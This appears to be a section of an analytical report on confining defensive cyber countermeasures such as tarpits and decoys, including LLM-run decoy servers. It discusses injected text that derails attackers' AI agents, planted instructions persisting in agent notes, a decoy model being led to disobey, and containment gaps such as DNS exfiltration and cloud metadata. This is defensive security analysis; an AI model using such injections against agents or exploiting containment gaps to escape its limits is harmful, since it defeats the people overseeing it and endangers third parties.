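A defender chooses the addresses in advance, so there can be days to decide and time for a colleague to check the list before anyone connects. During an attack, the defender may have only minutes to judge a client, as in the five-minute theft that Microsoft described. An administrator can find out from the organisation's own records whether an address is in use, whereas deciding whether a client is hostile requires facts about a stranger who may be lying. An attacker can often make a hostile request look harmless, but no request can make an unused address one that somebody needs.

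The main weakness of a choice made in advance is that it can become outdated. The Los Angeles Times reports that Syria recorded 1,602 casualties from mines and other leftover explosives in 2025, an increase of more than 50 per cent. Many civilians were returning home after the fall of the Assad government, which brought new people near explosives already in place. After a countermeasure is set up on a computer network, the company may assign a previously unused address to a new payroll server, or employees may begin using AI agents that try any password they find.

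A person applying a rule can notice such a change and allow for it, but a tarpit keeps running as before. Its placement therefore needs regular review, which is also a matter of policy.

How much the structure protects people depends on how hard it is to change. In 2003, 20 of the treaty's members were keeping Claymore mines to set off by command. According to Human Rights Watch, 11 of them had declared that they had either altered the mines so that a victim couldn't set them off or destroyed the tripwires and fuses. The other nine had made no such declaration, so a soldier might still have been able to make one of their mines a banned weapon by adding a tripwire.

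By this standard, most tarpits are more like a promise than an altered mine. An administrator can move LaBrea from an unused address to one in use by editing its exclusion list, and an intruder who takes over the machine can do the same. A router that blocks traffic for in-use addresses from reaching the tarpit would protect people better, unless the intruder can reconfigure the router too.

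## Which harmful capabilities can be confined this way

Few harmful capabilities are as mild as a tarpit's or as easy to keep away from innocent people. The three conditions for a confined countermeasure help to sort them, as do two more questions. One is whether the effect can reach people who never contacted the defender, as false statements can when they spread. The other is what limits the size of the effect, which matters for decompression bombs.

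The following classification is new.

| Capability | What it acts on | Ends when the initiator leaves? | Can the effect pass to others? | What limits its size | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | The client's time, connection and a little memory | Yes | Rarely | The client's time limit | Confinable |
| Imposed computation | The client's processor | Yes | Rarely | The puzzle's difficulty | Confinable |
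| Refusal of the defender's own service | The defender's service | Yes, unless the defender remembers the client | Only if it applies to a shared address | How long it lasts | Confinable |
| Diversion to a copy | Which of the defender's machines answers | Yes, unless the defender remembers the client | Only if it applies to a shared address | How long it lasts | Confinable |
| False information | The client's beliefs | No | Yes | Nothing | Partly confinable |
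| Injected text that derails an agent | The agent's next actions | Only if the agent keeps no notes | Yes, through notes and reports | What the agent has permission to do | Partly confinable |
| Recording of the attacker | The defender's storage | The recording does, but the record remains | Yes | What the client sends | Partly confinable |
| Destroying data | The client's disk | No | Yes, to anyone who needs the data | What the machine can delete | Not confinable |
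| Taking over a host | The client's machine | No | Yes | What the machine can reach | Not confinable |
| Flooding a network | Links that other people also use | No | Yes | The sender's capacity | Not confinable |
| Self-spreading code | Any machine with the right flaw | No | Yes, without help | The number of such machines | Not confinable |

### Costs that stop when the client leaves

Most of the capabilities that can be confined this way drain the client's resources during the exchange. If a client uses at most *c* of a resource per second and leaves after *t* seconds, it loses at most *ct*. A client on a machine rented for a dollar an hour loses about eight cents if it leaves a tarpit after five minutes. The delay can still have larger consequences elsewhere, such as holding up a hospital alarm, but the client can end it by leaving.

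Disconnecting gives no such protection against a command that wipes a disk. The command may finish within seconds, and the files stay lost after the client disconnects. Taking over a machine or releasing a worm also has effects that outlast the exchange.

A harm can be confined this way only if the client can end it. Flooding can't be confined, even though the network capacity it uses comes back as soon as the flood stops, because the sender decides when to stop. An ordinary server stops sending soon after the client closes a TCP connection, whereas a flood continues and also fills links that the client's neighbours use.

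BrickerBot, a program that appeared in 2017, shows why waiting for someone to make contact isn't enough to confine a countermeasure's effects. According to SiliconANGLE's *Nasty new bot bricks devices in ‘permanent denial-of-service’ attack* (2017), BrickerBot scanned for routers and similar devices with default passwords, then wiped their files, corrupted their storage and cut off their internet connections.

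Radware's *BrickerBot only attacks compromised devices* gives a different account of how BrickerBot chose its targets. Researchers at the security company opened a connection to one of BrickerBot's addresses, which closed it at once. Within seconds, the same address began attacking a honeypot on the researchers' internet connection, and it stopped after exactly 90 attempts. Radware concluded that BrickerBot was listening for infected devices and attacking whatever contacted it. If so, it chose its targets much as a tarpit does, but the owner of an infected router lost the router.

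### Information that outlasts the exchange

False information can be only partly confined, because the defender can stop giving it out but can't take it back. During the 2017 French presidential election, Emmanuel Macron's campaign expected a break-in and mixed fake documents with real ones, according to *#MacronLeaks falls flat* (Schultz, 2017). Two days before the vote, somebody published a huge collection of the campaign's files.

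CSIS's *The Macron Leaks* reports that the campaign's head of digital operations, Mounir Mahjoubi, boasted that his team had forged some of the documents. Within hours the whole collection was in doubt, and journalists couldn't quickly establish which files were genuine. *The Macron Leaks Operation*, a study published by the Atlantic Council and the French institute IRSEM, reports that the attackers had altered files too.

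The deception worked partly because it reached members of the public, who were not attackers. It probably did little harm in this case, since both accounts say the files contained no scandal. If the files had contained evidence of a crime, the same boast could have helped the campaign dismiss it.

The danger of injected text depends on what it makes an agent do. Text that persuades an agent to give up affects only the attack, but an instruction to scan an address may affect whoever owns that address. An agent that saves its notes could also carry a planted instruction into its next job or pass it to other agents.

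A recording stays on the defender's own systems, but the defender can use it against the client later. Cloudflare lists visitors who go deep into its maze and uses their behaviour to train bot-detection models for all its customers, so a person misidentified on one site could have trouble on many others. A defender can nearly confine a recording by limiting who sees it and deleting it after a fixed time.

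### A firewall that permits only replies

Suppose a language model runs a decoy server and writes its replies. The defender could instruct the model never to contact another machine, but the model might misinterpret the instruction or an attacker might get it to disobey. A firewall can block those connections without relying on the model.

NIST (2009), the US standards institute, describes firewalls that track the state of each connection and block packets that deviate from the expected state. For a decoy on port 22, such a firewall could work as follows:

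1. A client sends a connection request to port 22. The firewall has a rule that admits these requests, and it records the addresses and port numbers of both sides.
2. The decoy accepts the connection. The firewall recognises this packet as a reply on a recorded connection and lets it out.
3. The decoy tries to open a connection of its own, either to the client or to somebody else. This packet doesn't belong to a connection that the other side opened, so the firewall drops it.

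If BrickerBot had been behind this firewall, it could have answered Radware's test connection but not attacked the honeypot afterwards.

The nftables wiki's *Matching connection tracking stateful metainformation* documents how a common Linux firewall makes these decisions. The firewall classifies a connection as "new" while it has detected packets in only one direction, and as "established" once valid packets have travelled both ways. It can also check whether a packet is travelling in the original or reply direction. The wiki's example uses these states to block incoming connections on an ordinary computer. The administrator of a decoy would use them to filter outgoing traffic instead.

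Copying the example exactly would leave a gap, because it also accepts packets in the state "related". *libxt_conntrack*, a manual page for an older Linux firewall tool, explains that such a packet starts a new connection associated with an existing one. For example, in FTP, an old file transfer protocol, the server may open a second connection to send the data. A strict rule for a decoy must exclude these packets, even though this also blocks some useful error messages.

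Common cloud systems can impose the same limit. Kubernetes, which manages programs running in containers, restricts incoming and outgoing connections separately. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* explains that a group of containers can open any outgoing connection by default, so the administrator has to add a rule that denies all outgoing connections. Replies to permitted incoming connections still get through. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also lets replies leave a server regardless of its outgoing rules.

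These controls have gaps that can make a decoy look more isolated than it is:

- A Kubernetes rule has no effect unless the administrator has also installed network software that enforces it. Even then, the most common software ignores the rule for containers that share the host machine's network.
- AWS's security groups, the firewall rules attached to each server, don't filter traffic to Amazon's DNS service. They also don't filter requests for instance metadata, which is information about the server that can include temporary credentials.
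- Venugopal (2020) recommends a Kubernetes rule that blocks outgoing traffic except DNS lookups, but warns that it isn't a general protection against data theft. A program can hide stolen data in the names it looks up.

A decoy that only answers connections has little need to look up names, so its operator can usually block DNS as well.

Red Hat describes a stricter arrangement for Podman, a program that runs containers. The host computer opens a socket, the endpoint through which a program receives connections, and passes it to a container that has no network access of its own. In a demonstration, an echo server in the container answered clients normally, but someone with a command line inside the container couldn't download a web page until the restriction was removed. In a follow-up article, Red Hat also restricts Podman's own ability to create sockets, without affecting the socket it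 inherited.

This protects outsiders even if an intruder takes over the decoy, unless the intruder exploits a flaw in the operating system's kernel. It works less well for UDP, since a program can normally use one UDP socket to send packets to any address. A firewall still helps, but it can't detect whether the sender forged the return address, so even a rule that allows only replies would let a decoy take part in an amplification attack.

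An automated defender also needs a language model and a way to raise alerts. A small local model like AgentSnare's can run without internet access. A decoy that uses a commercial model needs a separate program that passes its requests only to the model's provider. Another program on the host can collect the alerts, so the decoy doesn't have to send them.

The model must also lack permission to change the firewall. AWS recommends allowing only specific people or programs to modify its security groups. If the model is one of them, it can change the rules meant to limit it.

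### Why replies need limits too

A reply-only firewall wouldn't stop Mantis or ArtexPot from delivering harmful content to an attacker's agent. It might block new connections from the attacker's machine to the defender, but code in the reply could still delete files on that machine or use it to contact a third party.

Some clients will send files without running any code from the server. MySQL's *Security Considerations for LOAD DATA LOCAL* concerns a feature that copies a file from the client's computer into a database table. The client requests the copy, but the server's reply names the file to send. An altered server could name a different file, and could request a file in reply to any command. It could obtain any file that the client's user had permission to read.

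The firewall would detect only one connection, opened by the client, with an ordinary reply from the server. MySQL now disables the feature by default in the client software it distributes, but a decoy's operator can't know what settings a visitor uses. The decoy therefore needs limits on what it may send.

A small program between the language model and the network can build each reply from a template, so that the model supplies only certain values. For example, a decoy database could return table rows and error messages but would have no template for requesting a file. A check like the one AgentSnare makes on its model's proposals could also reject addresses outside the defender's network.

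The same program can reject anything that a client might run or unpack, including scripts, documents with macros and archives. Cloudflare cleans the pages of AI Labyrinth to prevent cross-site scripting, in which a page runs unwanted code in a visitor's browser. A proof-of-work puzzle for browsers needs an exception because it is a script. A person could review one fixed script and let the automated defender change only the puzzle's difficulty, up to a maximum.

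This rule is hardest to enforce against LLM agents, because no filter can reliably separate a harmless sentence from one that some agent will act on. Short fields in a fixed template leave less room for instructions than free text, but they also make the decoy less convincing. If a defender lets a model improvise text, restricting the format won't fully control what that text makes an agent do.

The nftables firewall can count the bytes sent in each direction and stop matching a connection after, say, 100,000 bytes of replies. That would block a 10-megabyte decompression bomb. But 100,000 bytes of very repetitive data could still expand to about 100 megabytes, so the decoy should send its replies uncompressed. A client may also open many connections, each with its own allowance, unless the firewall limits their number.

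A size limit does little to shorten an exchange with a slow server. A tarpit that sends 100 bytes every ten seconds would take nearly three hours to reach 100,000. The firewall's timer doesn't help, because it restarts with every packet and by default lets an idle TCP connection last five days. The decoy, or a program in front of it, needs its own timer that starts when the connection opens and isn't reset by later packets.

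A tarpit with a time limit can still slow a scanner, though it would have released the worm threads that Graham held for more than a day. The scanner with 100 threads normally spends one second per thread on each address, so it covers 100 addresses a second. If 1 per cent of a network's addresses are tarpits and each releases a thread after ten minutes, the average time per address rises to 0.99 + 0.01 × 600 = 6.99 seconds, and the scanner covers about 14 addresses a second. The time limit prevents the defender from stopping the scanner completely, but it also frees a legitimate client that was mistaken for an attacker and has no time limit of its own.

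### How a misjudged client gets back in

A client also needs a way to end refusals and diversions that the defender remembers. OpenSSH, a widely used remote login program, provides a good model. According to OpenBSD's *sshd_config*, it penalizes addresses that behave suspiciously and can refuse their connections. A client that disconnects after a failed login receives a penalty of 5 seconds, and one that crashes the server receives 90 seconds. Refusals begin only after an address has built up at least 15 seconds of penalties, and last at most ten minutes by default.

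A penalty's effects aren't strictly confined to the attacker's interaction, but it expires automatically, and an administrator can exempt trusted addresses. It also doesn't affect existing connections, so an administrator who is already logged in can correct a mistake.

The program can track penalties for 65,536 IPv4 address ranges. When that list is full, it normally cancels some penalties early to make room. An administrator can instead have it refuse all non-exempt users until a penalty expires, but an attacker with enough addresses could then shut them all out.

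The penalties still affect honest users. OpenBSD's developers warned in *enable PerSourcePenalties by default* that the change might block legitimate traffic from people who share an address. In September 2025, a user setting up a new server reported that the standard tool for installing login keys had triggered a penalty. The tool tried about four keys and then couldn't install them. If each attempt counted as a failed login, four 5-second penalties would have added up to 20 seconds, which is above the 15-second threshold.

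Campbell-Lange (2025), in *(PerSource)Penalties default perhaps too aggressive?*, suggested adding the user's address to the exemption list beforehand or raising the threshold. The exemption works only if the administrator already knows the user's address. Anyone else has to wait, so the ten-minute maximum matters. Diversion to a shadow copy needs a similar time limit even more, because the person usually won't notice the diversion.

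### Attackers who go elsewhere

An attacker who leaves a confined countermeasure can attack someone else. A tarpit can't remove the worm from an infected server, and a shadow copy can't stop an ARTEX operator from entering the next company's address. BrickerBot destroyed some devices, which stopped them from attacking anyone. A defender who uses only confined countermeasures avoids doing that damage to owners but can't stop their devices from attacking others.

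Some of the protection may come from shifting attacks onto other organisations. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a month, spread evenly over 100 organisations, and ten of these organisations install decoys that drive them away immediately. If the attackers redirect those attempts, each of the other 90 organisations faces about 11 a month instead of ten. It is unclear how often attackers do this, and those who want one particular organisation's data have less reason to move on.

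Decoys that keep attackers busy are better for everyone else, because they leave attackers less time for other targets. But the effect on an attacker's total costs depends on how many targets have decoys. In Tracebit's tests, false leads almost quadrupled GPT-6 Astra's average bill. If one target in ten had similar defences, the average bill across all targets would rise by about 29 per cent. That might put off someone looking for quick profits, but not a well-funded government group or a criminal using a stolen key to a language model.

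Disabling an attacker's machines therefore remains a job for those with authority over them, such as their owners, internet providers and the courts. The defender can give them evidence. A recording that shows which addresses took part in an attack may let a provider warn its customers.
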